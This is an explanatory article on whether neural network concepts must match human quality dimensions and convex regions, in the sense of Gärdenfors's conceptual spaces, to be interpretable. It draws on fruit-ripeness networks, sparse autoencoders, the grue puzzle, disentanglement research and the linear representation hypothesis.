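# Whether neural network concepts must match human quality dimensions to be interpretable

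## What quality dimensions, convex regions and interpretability are

A neural network learns to sort pictures, words or sounds from examples, and what it learns takes the form of long lists of numbers. Interpretability is the effort to work out what those numbers stand for and how they lead to the network's output. People also sort things, by comparing qualities such as hue, pitch, weight and sweetness. The theory of conceptual spaces, from cognitive science, treats ordinary concepts as regions in spaces built from such comparisons. Some of its supporters have proposed interpreting neural networks in the same terms, which raises the question of whether a network's internal concepts must have this human structure before anyone can understand them.

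A neural network can evidently grade the ripeness of fruit well from light that no person can see. In *Fruit-HSNet*, Ben Jmaa, Chaieb and Fabijańska (2026) trained a small network to label avocados, kiwis and other fruit as unripe, ripe or overripe. They used images from hyperspectral cameras, which record reflected light in more than two hundred narrow bands of wavelength, whereas an ordinary camera records three broad ones. One camera covered 400 to 1,000 nanometres, which includes visible light and some near-infrared. Two others covered 920 to 1,730 nanometres, which is infrared light invisible to people. The network judged kiwi ripeness correctly 70.83% of the time with the first camera and 88.89% of the time with an infrared one. For avocados, the figures were 83.33% and 88.89%. These are rough figures from a data set with 568 kiwi images and 461 avocado images, and the infrared camera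 did worse at grading kiwi firmness (66.67% against 78.26%).

A shopper judges ripeness by colour and softness. Varga, Makowski and Zell (2021) point out in *Measuring the Ripeness of Fruit with Hyperspectral Imaging and Deep Learning* that skin colour is enough for bananas. The infrared network cannot use visible colour. Ben Jmaa and colleagues suggest that it detects changes in water absorption and chemical composition, but they measured its accuracy and did not examine what its layers represent. If someone did examine the layers, would they have to find something like colour and softness before they could say they understood the network, or would an orderly account in terms of infrared reflectance be enough?

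### Quality dimensions, domains and the apple

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. A quality dimension is a respect in which people can compare and order things. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) gives temperature, weight, brightness and pitch as examples. He means "dimension" literally, so each one has a geometry. Weight, for example, is a half-line that starts at zero. Some dimensions have only a discrete structure. For example, the distance between two biological species is the length of the path between them on the evolutionary tree.

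Gärdenfors separates psychological dimensions from scientific ones. Experiments on how people judge similarity determine the structure of a psychological dimension, while a theory of the world determines the structure of a scientific one. People feel weight, but they have to learn about mass from Newtonian mechanics. Mass is therefore a scientific dimension, as is infrared reflectance. The line between the two kinds can move because people acquire new dimensions. Small children, for example, confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they start to represent the two separately only at about age five. Anyone who says that a network must use "human" dimensions therefore has to say whether those include the dimensions a physicist has learned.

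Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013), in *What is a domain?*, call dimensions integral if a thing cannot have a value on one without having a value on the other, and separable if it can. Pitch and loudness are integral, as are hue and brightness, while size and hue are separable. Psychologists test for this with reaction times. They show people shapes that are large or small and green or yellow, and ask them to sort by size as fast as they can. In one condition the colour stays constant and in another it varies. If the variation slows people down, they cannot ignore the irrelevant dimension, and the pair counts as integral. In a second test the two dimensions vary in step, and faster sorting is also a sign of integrality.

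A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Colour is the standard example. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors describes it using three dimensions: hue, a circle running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red; saturation, a line from grey to full intensity; and brightness, a line from black to white.

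A conceptual space is a similarity space made of one or more domains. Objects are points in it, and the closer two points lie, the more alike people judge the objects to be. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, use straight-line distance within a domain and add up the distances across domains. Leaving weights aside, two fruits that differ by 3 in saturation and by 4 in brightness are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart in colour. If they also differ by 2 in size, they are 5 + 2 = 7 apart overall.

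Gärdenfors distinguishes properties, which occupy a region of a single domain, from concepts that draw on regions in several domains. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, matches properties with adjectives and concepts with nouns, so "red" is a property and "apple" is a concept. The apple concept has a region in colour (green through yellow to red), one in shape (roundish) and one in taste (sweet to sour). It also includes weights for how much each domain matters, and information about how the regions correlate, since a greener apple is often sourer. The weights change with the situation, and Gärdenfors and Löhndorf observe that taste matters most to someone eating the apple, while shape matters most to someone using it as a ball to play with an infant.

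The prototype of a concept is its most typical point, and people judge other cases by how far they are from it. The prototype of an apple doesn't have to match any actual apple. A prototype can also lack a value on some dimensions. For example, a prototypical bird has a general shape but presumably no particular age.

### Convex regions

Gärdenfors adds a condition on the regions. A natural concept, he proposes, is a convex one, meaning that whatever lies between two members is also a member. His reasons have to do with learning, memory and communication. In symbols, a set C is convex if, for any two points x and y in C and every number t from 0 to 1, the point

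tx + (1 − t)y

is also in C. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) uses the same condition to define a concept with sharp boundaries.

Suppose people call two colours of the same hue red, and the colours' saturation and brightness, scored from 0 to 10, are x = (8, 4) and y = (4, 6). With t = ½ the formula gives (6, 5), and with t = ¼ it gives (5, 5.5). If "red" is convex, the colours at both of these points are also red, as is every other colour on the straight line between x and y. A region with a dent, a hole or a gap is not convex.

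Bechberger and Kühnberger count a point as lying between two others when the detour through it adds nothing to the distance. Since they add up distances across domains, the points between two others fill a whole box with the original points at opposite corners, rather than just the straight line connecting them. They illustrate the odd results with age and height, treated as separate domains. A two-year-old who is 0.85 metres tall and a twelve-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall are 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 apart. A two-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall is 0.75 from the first child and 10 from the second, which also adds up to 10.75. This third child therefore lies "between" the other two, and a convex concept of "child" that includes both would have to include the third as well. Bechberger and Kühnberger prefer star-shaped regions, which need only contain everything between a central area and each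 other member, but they say they know of no psychological data supporting this idea.

Likewise, a claim that a neural network's concepts are convex has no definite meaning until someone specifies the space and the measure of distance. Researchers test networks for convexity along straight lines or, in the case of graph convexity, along shortest paths through neighbouring data points.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

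The fruit network shows in outline how an input becomes a set of numbers that one could search for concepts. Ben Jmaa and colleagues reduce each image from the infrared camera used on kiwis to two lists of 252 numbers, one describing texture and the other the spectrum of the central pixel. A layer of the network computes 512 different weighted sums of these 504 numbers and sets the negative results to zero. The next layer turns the 512 numbers into 256, from which the network computes a score for each grade of ripeness. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are correct.

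The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is an activation vector, and the space of such vectors is that layer's latent space. Language models split text into short pieces and give each piece a vector, and every layer adds its own contribution to that vector, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

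The mathematical dimensions of a latent space are not quality dimensions. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes the dimensions of word embeddings, which are vectors computed from the words that appear near each word, as "essentially meaningless". Individual neurons in larger networks are not much more meaningful, since many of them respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that a network represents and uses. A network can encode a feature in any form, such as a single neuron, a direction in latent space or a curved surface. Some features may be alien, meaning that a model uses them but people have no ready concept for them. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for what people can interpret, but they allow that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description.

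Researchers can look for features with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's activations. To find out whether the fruit network carries information about sugar, they would measure the sugar in some kiwis, fit a regression from activation vectors to sugar content, and test its predictions on other kiwis. Accurate predictions would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Gärdenfors notes that ripeness and colour vary together in fruit, so a probe might well predict skin colour from the activations of an infrared network that has never received visible light.

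A probe can only look for what the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which learns a large dictionary of directions in latent space and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of just a few of them:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Here D is the dictionary of directions, and z gives the amount of each direction in h. For a layer of 512 numbers, the dictionary might have 4,096 directions, but any one input uses only a few dozen. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately and penalises it for using many directions. The directions have no labels, so a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and guesses what those inputs have in common.

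### Four senses of "interpretable"

Imagine that a sparse autoencoder finds a direction in the fruit network that is strongly active for ripe kiwis. Someone who says that this feature is interpretable could mean any of four things:

- A person can name it, for instance as "water content".
- A person can predict, for a kiwi the network has not yet processed, whether the feature will be active.
- A person can change it with known effects, so that turning it up pushes the verdict towards "overripe" and leaves other behaviour alone.
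- A person can explain the computation it serves: how the network derives it from the reflectance bands and what later layers do with it.

Barez and colleagues propose measurements relevant to each of these, though they group them differently. For names, they ask whether several people interpret the same explanation alike. For prediction, they compare how often people foresee a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. For interventions, they measure how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers disable the components in question, and how much this affects other behaviours. For explanations of a computation, they also test completeness by measuring how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.

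Someone can have one of the four abilities without another. An engineer with a spectrometer might predict the kiwi feature perfectly from reflectance at three wavelengths but have no everyday word for it. Researchers have found a direction in language models that can be used to make them refuse more or fewer requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. Conversely, identifying a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

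### Two requirements

Gärdenfors complained in 2004 that neural networks largely lacked a higher-level theory of representation, and he proposed conceptual spaces as one. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) goes further and recommends conceptual spaces as a style of design that makes networks more transparent and their hidden layers easier to interpret. The claim that networks *must* have this structure to be interpretable is much stronger than the claim that it helps, and it has two parts.

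The domain requirement is that a network is interpretable only if its representations decompose into human-like domains, such as colour, shape and taste. Single entries of an activation vector need not match human dimensions. For example, if one entry were sweetness plus firmness and another were sweetness minus firmness, sweetness could still be recovered as half their sum. The convexity requirement is that a network's concepts are interpretable only if they occupy convex regions, whatever the axes of the space represent.

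A concept can use human quality dimensions without forming a convex region, and vice versa. A grocer's concept of unsaleable fruit, for example, covers fruit that is too hard and fruit that is too soft. If softness runs from 0 to 10 and fruit between 3 and 7 is fit for sale, kiwis at 1 and 9 are both unsaleable, but a kiwi at the midpoint, 5, is not. A network with this concept would use a human dimension and a region in two pieces, yet the concept would be easy to understand. A defender of convexity can reply that "unsaleable" is really two natural concepts joined by an "or", and Gärdenfors proposes convexity as a criterion only for natural concepts. But the requirement would then apply only to the building blocks of a network's concepts, and someone would have to identify them.

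For the opposite case, suppose a network calls a kiwi ripe whenever a certain weighted sum of 252 infrared readings exceeds a threshold. If kiwis x and y both pass, so does every mixture of them, because the sum for tx + (1 − t)y is t times the sum for x plus (1 − t) times the sum for y, and both sums exceed the threshold. The region is convex, but the weighted sum may not correspond to anything a person can see, feel or taste. In any network that ends by computing a weighted sum for each class and picking the largest, every class fills a convex region of the last latent space, whatever the network has learned. Convexity is therefore more informative when found in earlier layers.

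Someone can reject the domain requirement and still require some regular geometry, such as convex regions or the straight directions of the linear representation hypothesis. Someone who rejects both requirements can hold that networks have sound concepts that people lack and might learn. Both requirements state necessary conditions for interpretability, so a counterexample can refute them, but no number of features that meet them can prove them. For example, one feature that people came to understand even though it didn't fit human domains would refute the domain requirement, at least for the sense of "interpretable" in which they understood it.

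## The case for human dimensions and convex regions

The case for human-like structure starts from the problem of choosing a level of description. A full list of a network's connection weights explains almost nothing to a reader. A list of the labels it assigns is readable but doesn't explain why two inputs received the same label. Gärdenfors finds the symbolic level too coarse for many purposes and the connectionist level of units and connections too fine-grained, and he places conceptual spaces between them. The three levels are compatible descriptions of one system at different resolutions.

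Vowels show what the conceptual level can add. People could recognise vowels long before anyone knew how they did it. Phoneticians discovered that a vowel's first two formants, which are higher frequencies that sound together with the basic pitch, are generally enough to identify it. In 1961 Fairbanks and Grubb studied how speakers of American English produce and recognise vowels. Gärdenfors plots their results with the two formants on logarithmic axes, and the good examples of each vowel fill a convex region.

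Someone studying a neural network would also like to find a few dimensions on which its categories form compact regions. But formants, like mass, are dimensions that people had to learn about from science. If they count as human, then the domain requirement is only that the dimensions be ones people can learn to use in a description. This is much weaker than requiring dimensions that people perceive directly, such as hue and sweetness.

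Brains do not seem to have one neuron per human quality dimension, and a network need not either. Balkenius, in *Are There Dimensions in the Brain?*, observes that some brain cells respond to faces but none respond to the length of a nose. He suggests that a quality dimension consists of many cells, some broadly tuned and some narrowly, each responding most strongly to a preferred value. A value on the dimension is then a pattern of activity across these cells.

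### Learning, filling gaps and sharing

Gärdenfors uses convexity to explain how people can learn a concept from a few examples. If a concept is a region around a prototype, a learner only has to remember the prototype's location and can judge new cases by their distance from it. For eleven colour words in a three-dimensional space, the learner would store 33 numbers. Gärdenfors quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that some spacing of qualities must exist before any learning can begin, because a learner to whom all things seemed equally alike could never form a habit.

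Convex vocabularies also seem to be easier for artificial neural networks to learn. *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* describes an experiment in which simple networks learned made-up colour-naming systems. How well they learned each system correlated strongly with how convex it was. But the experimenters chose these vocabularies, so the result does not show which categories a network forms when it isn't given words.

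A learner with a convex concept can also fill the gaps between known examples. Balkenius simulated a network of 70 cells tuned to values along a single dimension, and trained it on two members of a category, at 0.3 and 0.7. The network's output also rose for the values in between, so a suitable threshold marked off one unbroken interval. When he added a counterexample at 0.5, the category was no longer convex, so convexity in this network was a default that a single contrary case could override.

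Finally, people have to share their concepts. Gärdenfors takes up the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's suggestion that conceptual spaces may have a simple structure because such structures are efficient to share. In 2013 Massimo Warglien and Gärdenfors formalized this idea. They modelled a conversation as a series of adjustments to what the speakers have in mind. The conversation succeeds when it reaches a point that further adjustment doesn't change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists if the adjustment is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself. Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also holds for a kidney-shaped region, because it can be stretched into a disc, but it fails for a ring, because a rotation can move every point of the ring.

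Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, argued that convexity need not be assumed, because convex categories emerge as communication strategies evolve. Hernández Conde objects that Jäger's model measures similarity by straight-line distance. That choice already makes the categories convex, so the model is not independent evidence that they are. Skinner (2025), in *Convexity is a Fundamental Feature of Efficient Semantic Compression in Probability Spaces*, links convexity to efficient communication through a probabilistic model of colour.

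According to the argument from sharing, human concepts have a simple geometry partly because people must communicate them. Nobody needs to communicate what is in a network's hidden layer, so this reason doesn't apply there. Only the arguments from learning and filling gaps apply to neural networks.

### Why nearest prototypes give convex regions

Hernández Conde's complaint about Jäger rests on a geometric argument that is also Gärdenfors's main link between convexity and psychology. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If people assign each new case to the nearest prototype, or most typical example, they divide the space into one cell per prototype, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. When distance is measured in a straight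 line, every cell is convex.

To see why, take colours of a single reddish hue, scored from 0 to 10 for saturation and brightness. Let there be three prototypes: dark grey at a = (2, 2), maroon at b = (8, 2) and pale pink at c = (2, 8). A colour x is at least as close to dark grey as to maroon if

|x − a|² ≤ |x − b|².

Both sides contain the term |x|² when multiplied out. These terms cancel, which leaves

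2x · (b − a) ≤ |b|² − |a|².

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. With the numbers filled in, the condition is 12 × saturation ≤ 60, or saturation ≤ 5. The colours that satisfy it fill a half-plane, which is everything on one side of the line midway between the two prototypes. The same steps give a brightness of 5 as the border between dark grey and pale pink, and the line where saturation equals brightness as the border between maroon and pale pink. The cells are therefore:

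- dark grey: saturation and brightness both at most 5;
- maroon: saturation at least 5, and brightness no higher than saturation;
- pale pink: brightness at least 5, and saturation no higher than brightness.

A half-plane is convex because, if two points satisfy a linear condition, every point between them does too. Each cell is the overlap of two half-planes, so if two colours lie in a cell, the colours between them lie in both half-planes and therefore in the cell. The same proof works for any number of prototypes and dimensions.

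The layout of the cells can carry information missing from a list of names. Gärdenfors describes Jean Petitot's model of the consonants b, d, g, p, t and k, which has one dimension for voicing and one for where in the mouth the speaker makes the sound. The cells for p and d share a border but those for b and t do not, so Petitot infers that b and t contrast more sharply than p and d do.

### Colour words across languages

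The proof shows that categories are convex if people sort by nearest prototype and straight-line distance. The best data on whether people's categories really are convex are about colour. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour chips. *Natural color categories are convex sets* (Jäger 2009) used these data to test Gärdenfors's conjecture that colour terms in all languages pick out convex regions.

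Jäger simplified the naming data using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in a data set. He then examined the resulting categories in CIELab, a standard colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The simplified data supported the conjecture. Because the simplification removed much of the irregularity in individual answers, the finding applies to the shared pattern of naming rather than to every choice each speaker made.

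In *Colors, features and power laws*, Jäger describes the result as convexity "with a good approximation". He also concludes from the same survey that colour-naming systems range gradually from probable to improbable, with no sharp line between possible and impossible ones. That fits a strong tendency towards convexity better than a strict law.

Hernández Conde accepts that the evidence for colour and similar sensory domains is favourable, but he sees no guarantee that other concepts behave in the same way. He notes that Gärdenfors has acknowledged this. The colour evidence is also limited because Jäger's result concerns regions in CIELab, a space designed so that distances would match the differences people see.

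### Grue and the choice of dimensions

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows most clearly why choosing the right space matters. A thing is grue if it is green before the year 2100 or blue from 2100 onwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Someone who generalises from "green" expects emeralds to be green in 2100, while someone who generalises from "grue" expects them to be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people can safely extend it to new cases, and asked why green is projectible and grue is not.

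Whether a color's definition mentions a date depends on which color words we start with, so the date in grue's definition is not by itself a reason to dismiss it. We define grue as green before 2100 and blue afterwards, and bleen as the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards".

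In 1990 Gärdenfors proposed that projectible properties are convex regions of a conceptual space. Suppose the space has one dimension for hue, with green at 120° and blue at 240°, and another for time. A green thing in 2095 and a blue thing in 2135 are both grue. A quarter of the way from the first to the second is a thing with a hue of 150° in 2105. It is still green, but by then only blue things are grue. Green is convex, but grue is not, because this point lies between two grue things without being grue itself.

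However, someone who thinks in terms of grue can redraw the space by replacing the hue axis with one that runs from grue to bleen. In the new space, grue is a single block and green is in two pieces. Convexity therefore excludes grue only if hue is already the right dimension.

Ordinary concepts depend on coordinates as well. Place colours of equal brightness on a disc with grey in the centre, so that hue is the angle and saturation is the distance from the centre. Let "saturated" cover all colours with a radius of 0.9 to 1.1, which form a ring. The colours with radius 1 at 0° and 90° are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), and its radius is

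√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

This point is in the hole of the ring, so "saturated" is not convex. If the coordinates are hue and saturation instead, the colour halfway between (0°, 1) and (90°, 1) is (45°, 1), which is saturated. In these coordinates the concept is a strip, which is convex.

The reverse can also happen. The colours on the disc whose horizontal coordinate is at most 0.5 form a convex region if one measures along straight lines, but not if one measures by hue. The region includes the colours with radius 1 and hues of 60° and 300°. Halfway between them by hue, going the short way round, is the colour with radius 1 and hue 0°, which is outside the region because its horizontal coordinate is 1.

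Changing coordinates by rotating the axes, stretching them or replacing them with independent weighted sums keeps straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle, so convex regions stay convex. Bending the space can destroy convexity. A typical layer of a neural network computes weighted sums, which preserves convexity, and then sets the negative ones to zero, which bends the space. A concept can therefore be convex in one layer and not in the next, even if the network still separates exactly the same inputs.

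For these reasons the theory needs privileged dimensions, and Gärdenfors explains where they come from. Some, such as those of ordinary space, are largely innate, because animals that represented their surroundings badly were at a disadvantage. People acquire others in childhood, from their culture or from science. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, concludes that this account does not fully solve Goodman's puzzle, because it justifies reasoning with natural concepts only by showing that such reasoning works. He thinks a full answer needs a stronger, metaphysical notion of naturalness.

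Justifying dimensions by their usefulness does not favour human ones. Infrared reflectance is as useful to a network that grades fruit from infrared light as hue is to people, and regions that are convex in the network's space would be natural by the same standard. Gärdenfors's account explains why people have the dimensions they have, but gives no reason why a system with other inputs and tasks should share them. The domain requirement can then be defended only as a claim about the people interpreting the network, who may be unable to follow a description in terms they have not learned.

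### Where convexity fails

Even with the dimensions settled, human concepts may not be convex. Hernández Conde begins with the measure of distance. A general formula for the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p = 2 gives straight-line distance and p = 1 gives city-block distance, the sum of the differences. The theory assumes p = 2 within a domain and p = 1 across domains. But Hernández Conde cites a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai in which the best fit for integral dimensions was p = 1.7. He plots the cells around four prototypes for several values of p, and all the cells are convex only for p = 2. Since the borders straighten as p approaches 2, a value of 1.7 does more damage to an exact requirement than to an approximate one.

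With city-block distance, a concept defined by its prototype can easily fail to be convex. Suppose two kinds of fruit have prototypes at (1, 1) and (9, 5) for sweetness and size, which are separable dimensions. A fruit at (6, 1) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and a fruit at (2, 9) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both belong to the first concept. The fruit halfway between them, at (4, 5), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second concept and the first is not convex.

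Unequal weights can make a region non-convex even when p = 2. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs but few foxes might be more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples behind the concept. The multiplier is 2 for a single fox and close to 1 for very many dogs. If the fox prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (3, 0), an animal counts as a fox only inside a circle of radius 2 centred on (−1, 0). The dog region surrounds this circle, so it has a hole in it and includes animals on the far side of the foxes, such as one at (−4, 0). Hernández Conde says psychologists would have to test whether people weight concepts in this way.

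He also argues that combining convex properties can produce a non-convex concept. Apples may be red or green, but orange lies between red and green. Swans may be black or white, but every path from black to white passes through colours that swans don't have. Mountains may be tall and narrow or somewhat lower and wide, and the border of the concept need not run straight between these cases.

The swan example is weaker than it looks because a conceptual space contains possible objects as well as actual ones. If a grey bird had the shape and habits of a swan, most people would presumably call it a swan, so the concept may cover the gap between the colours of existing swans. This defence of convexity is harder to apply to concepts that do exclude intermediate cases, such as the grocer's "unsaleable".

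### Star-shaped regions and other replies

One response is to ask for less. Hernández Conde shows that sorting by nearest prototype guarantees only star-shaped regions, in which everything between a member and the prototype is also a member. Suppose an object O is nearest to prototype P, let A be any point on the straight line from O to P, and let Q be another prototype. Then

d(O, A) + d(A, P) = d(O, P) ≤ d(O, Q) ≤ d(O, A) + d(A, Q).

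Subtracting d(O, A) from both ends gives d(A, P) ≤ d(A, Q), so A is also at least as close to P as to any rival. The proof holds for every p of 1 or more. A star-shaped region also has a centre from which typicality can fall off, and a learner can still store the region as a single point, so the arguments from prototypes and from economy of memory support star shapes just as well as convex ones. Hernández Conde suggests star-shapedness as a possible weaker condition, but not a required one. His own weighted distances can produce regions that fail this condition too, since the dog region with a hole in it is not star-shaped around the dog prototype.

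Bechberger and Kühnberger arrive at star shapes from a different problem. A convex box can record the ranges of children's ages and heights, but not that the two rise together, so it has to include a two-year-old who is as tall as a much older child. They therefore build a concept from several overlapping boxes that share a central area. The resulting region is always star-shaped and can represent the correlation between age and height.

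They could have kept convexity by using straight-line distance everywhere, because a slanted ellipse is convex along straight lines. They decided against it because city-block distance better fits people's similarity ratings for things that differ in both size and brightness, and because domains would lose most of their effect on distance if straight-line distance were used everywhere. If a network's representations divide into human-like domains that combine by city-block distance, and its concepts must be convex by that same measure, then no concept can represent the tendency of greener apples to be sourer. Anyone who defends both human-like domains and convexity must therefore partly give up one of them or measure convexity along straight lines.

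The philosopher Corina Strößner points out that most arguments for convexity concern concepts within one domain, such as colours. But the usual examples of natural concepts, such as kinds of animals and plants, involve several domains. Convexity may therefore be a good condition for the naturalness of "red" without explaining what makes "apple" natural.

In 2020, Igor Douven and Gärdenfors proposed, more generally, that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative, and its prototypes represent their own cells well and are easy to tell apart. On this view, good design tends to produce convex concepts, and an occasional exception does no great harm. But the best design depends on the user's memory, senses and purposes, so a large network with different memory and senses could be well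 designed and still divide the world differently than humans do.

### Building human domains into networks

If networks do not have to form human domains, engineers can try to make them do so. One approach, disentanglement, aims to give each underlying factor of the data its own latent dimension. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image into a bell curve on each of several latent dimensions, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a point drawn from those curves. Training penalises both poor copies and curves that differ from a standard bell curve. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which strengthens the second penalty by a factor β greater than 1. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues recount in *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) that single dimensions could then correspond to the lighting of a face or the width of a chair, even though training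 used no labels.

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can never guarantee this result. Some assumption about the model and the data has to help. The reason is simple in the case of bell curves. Let z₁ stand for size and z₂ for colour, and suppose that they vary independently, each with a standard bell curve. Define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

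Suppose one model has a dimension for size and another for colour, while a second model has two blends of them. If size and colour vary independently with standard bell curves, the blends can also vary independently with standard bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the mixing will then produce the same images equally often, so unlabelled images cannot be used to tell which model is right, however many there are. Convexity does not help either, because the mixing is linear and every region that is convex in one model is convex in the other. Quine had argued that some of the spacing of qualities must precede learning, and here too something besides the unlabelled images has to pick out the dimensions. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of images that share some of their factors can be enough, even without labels for the factors.

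Shaikh and colleagues specified the domains in advance. They generated images of squares, triangles and circles, labelled each with its colour, size, shape and vertical position, and reserved one latent dimension for each of these domains. They replaced the single standard bell curve with a separate curve for each word, so "red" is a mean and a variance on the colour dimension. During training, the curve for a red image moves towards the curve for "red", which also adapts to the images. To classify a new image, they compare its curve on each dimension with the curves for the words and choose the closest.

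After training on 3,000 images, the model named colour and shape correctly in all 300 test images. Its accuracy was 99% for size and 97% for position. With 12,000 training images, a single label per image was enough for at least 92% accuracy in every domain. An extra dimension meant for leftover variation also carried some information about size, so the separation was not perfect.

The order of the concepts is more informative than the accuracy. The means for the words started at random, and the labels didn't indicate that orange is next to red. When Shaikh and colleagues trained the model on seven colours, it arranged them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green, which is their order around the circle of hues. Other runs started at different points on the circle. The network had learned by itself which colours are neighbours, although the researchers had specified the domain.

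Shaikh and colleagues built in the convexity of the model's concepts when they chose bell curves, because the region where a bell curve exceeds a threshold is always convex. The model also treats the domains as independent, and they leave concepts such as "banana", in which colour and sweetness vary together, for later work. They consider this level of supervision unlikely to scale to realistic images. Their model shows that human domains make a small network easy to read, but not that a network without them would be unreadable.

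A person can label an image as red or blue, but most people could not say where a drawing of a bird falls on the dimensions of shape. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore started from judgments of similarity. In an earlier study, 62 people rated how alike 60 line drawings of everyday objects looked, and Bechberger and a colleague turned the ratings into a space in which drawings that look alike lie close together. In this space, categories whose members look alike, such as birds, formed small convex regions, and people's ratings of elongation, curvature and orientation matched directions.

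Bechberger and Kühnberger trained networks to predict where a drawing belongs in this space. Because they had only 60 drawings, they made thousands of altered copies and trained the networks on a second task at the same time, either naming sketches or reconstructing them. On drawings not used in training, the best network accounted for about 58% of the variation in position in a four-dimensional space. The best result for any number of dimensions was about 61%, in a two-dimensional space. Bechberger and Kühnberger say these results are not good enough for practical use. They suspect that the networks were too small and the rated drawings too few, and they cite a study of 360 rocks that reached about 77% with a more complex network.

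In 2004 Gärdenfors wrote that the main obstacle to applying his theory was not knowing the relevant dimensions. Psychologists had worked out the geometry of almost no dimensions except perceptual ones, and had only a sketchy idea of how people conceive of shape. The domain requirement has the same problem. Before researchers can reject a network as uninterpretable because its representations do not match human domains, they have to know what those domains are, and that work is far from complete outside colour and a few other sensory domains.

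## The case that regular geometry is enough

One can require a representation to have regular geometry without requiring its dimensions to match human ones. On this view, people understand a representation if they know its shape and its part in the computation, even if they don't use its axes themselves. The engineer who could predict the kiwi feature from reflectance but had no word for it would understand it once they also learned the shape its values form and how later layers turn them into a verdict. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire expects "neural geometry" to allow both a holistic understanding of models and fine-grained control over them.

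The shape of a representation and its role in the model need separate evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that researchers often confuse a claim about how a representation forms with a claim about how the model uses it. To support a claim about use, researchers have to change the representation and find the predicted change in the output, because a probe cannot show how the model uses the representation.

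### Straight directions

The simplest regular geometry gives each feature its own direction in latent space. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state formally. An activation vector h, made of d numbers, satisfies the hypothesis if it is exactly a sum Dz of the kind that a sparse autoencoder approximates, where the dictionary D has c directions of length 1. There are three conditions:

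- The dictionary has far more directions than h has numbers (c ≫ d).
- The directions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is at most some small ε in size.
- At most k entries of z differ from zero, where k is far smaller than c.

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions in it has a typical magnitude of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If h contains eight features, each with strength 1, its dot product with one of their directions is 1 plus an error of roughly √7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.1 from the other seven. With 32,000 features active at once, the error would be about 6.5, much larger than the correct value of 1. A network can therefore store many features this way only if few are active at a time.

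The directions need not match the first description a person thinks of. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") were 99% accurate in the fourth layer. If "black", "mine" and "black to move" are scored as +1 and their opposites as −1, colour equals ownership times turn. No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives that product, so a linear probe can detect ownership and still miss colour. Nanda and colleagues found the regular geometry by changing their description of the board, and the new description is as easy to understand as the old one.

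Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that store a token's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that they never claimed the feature in a counterexample was a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one model, one layer, one feature and one data set.

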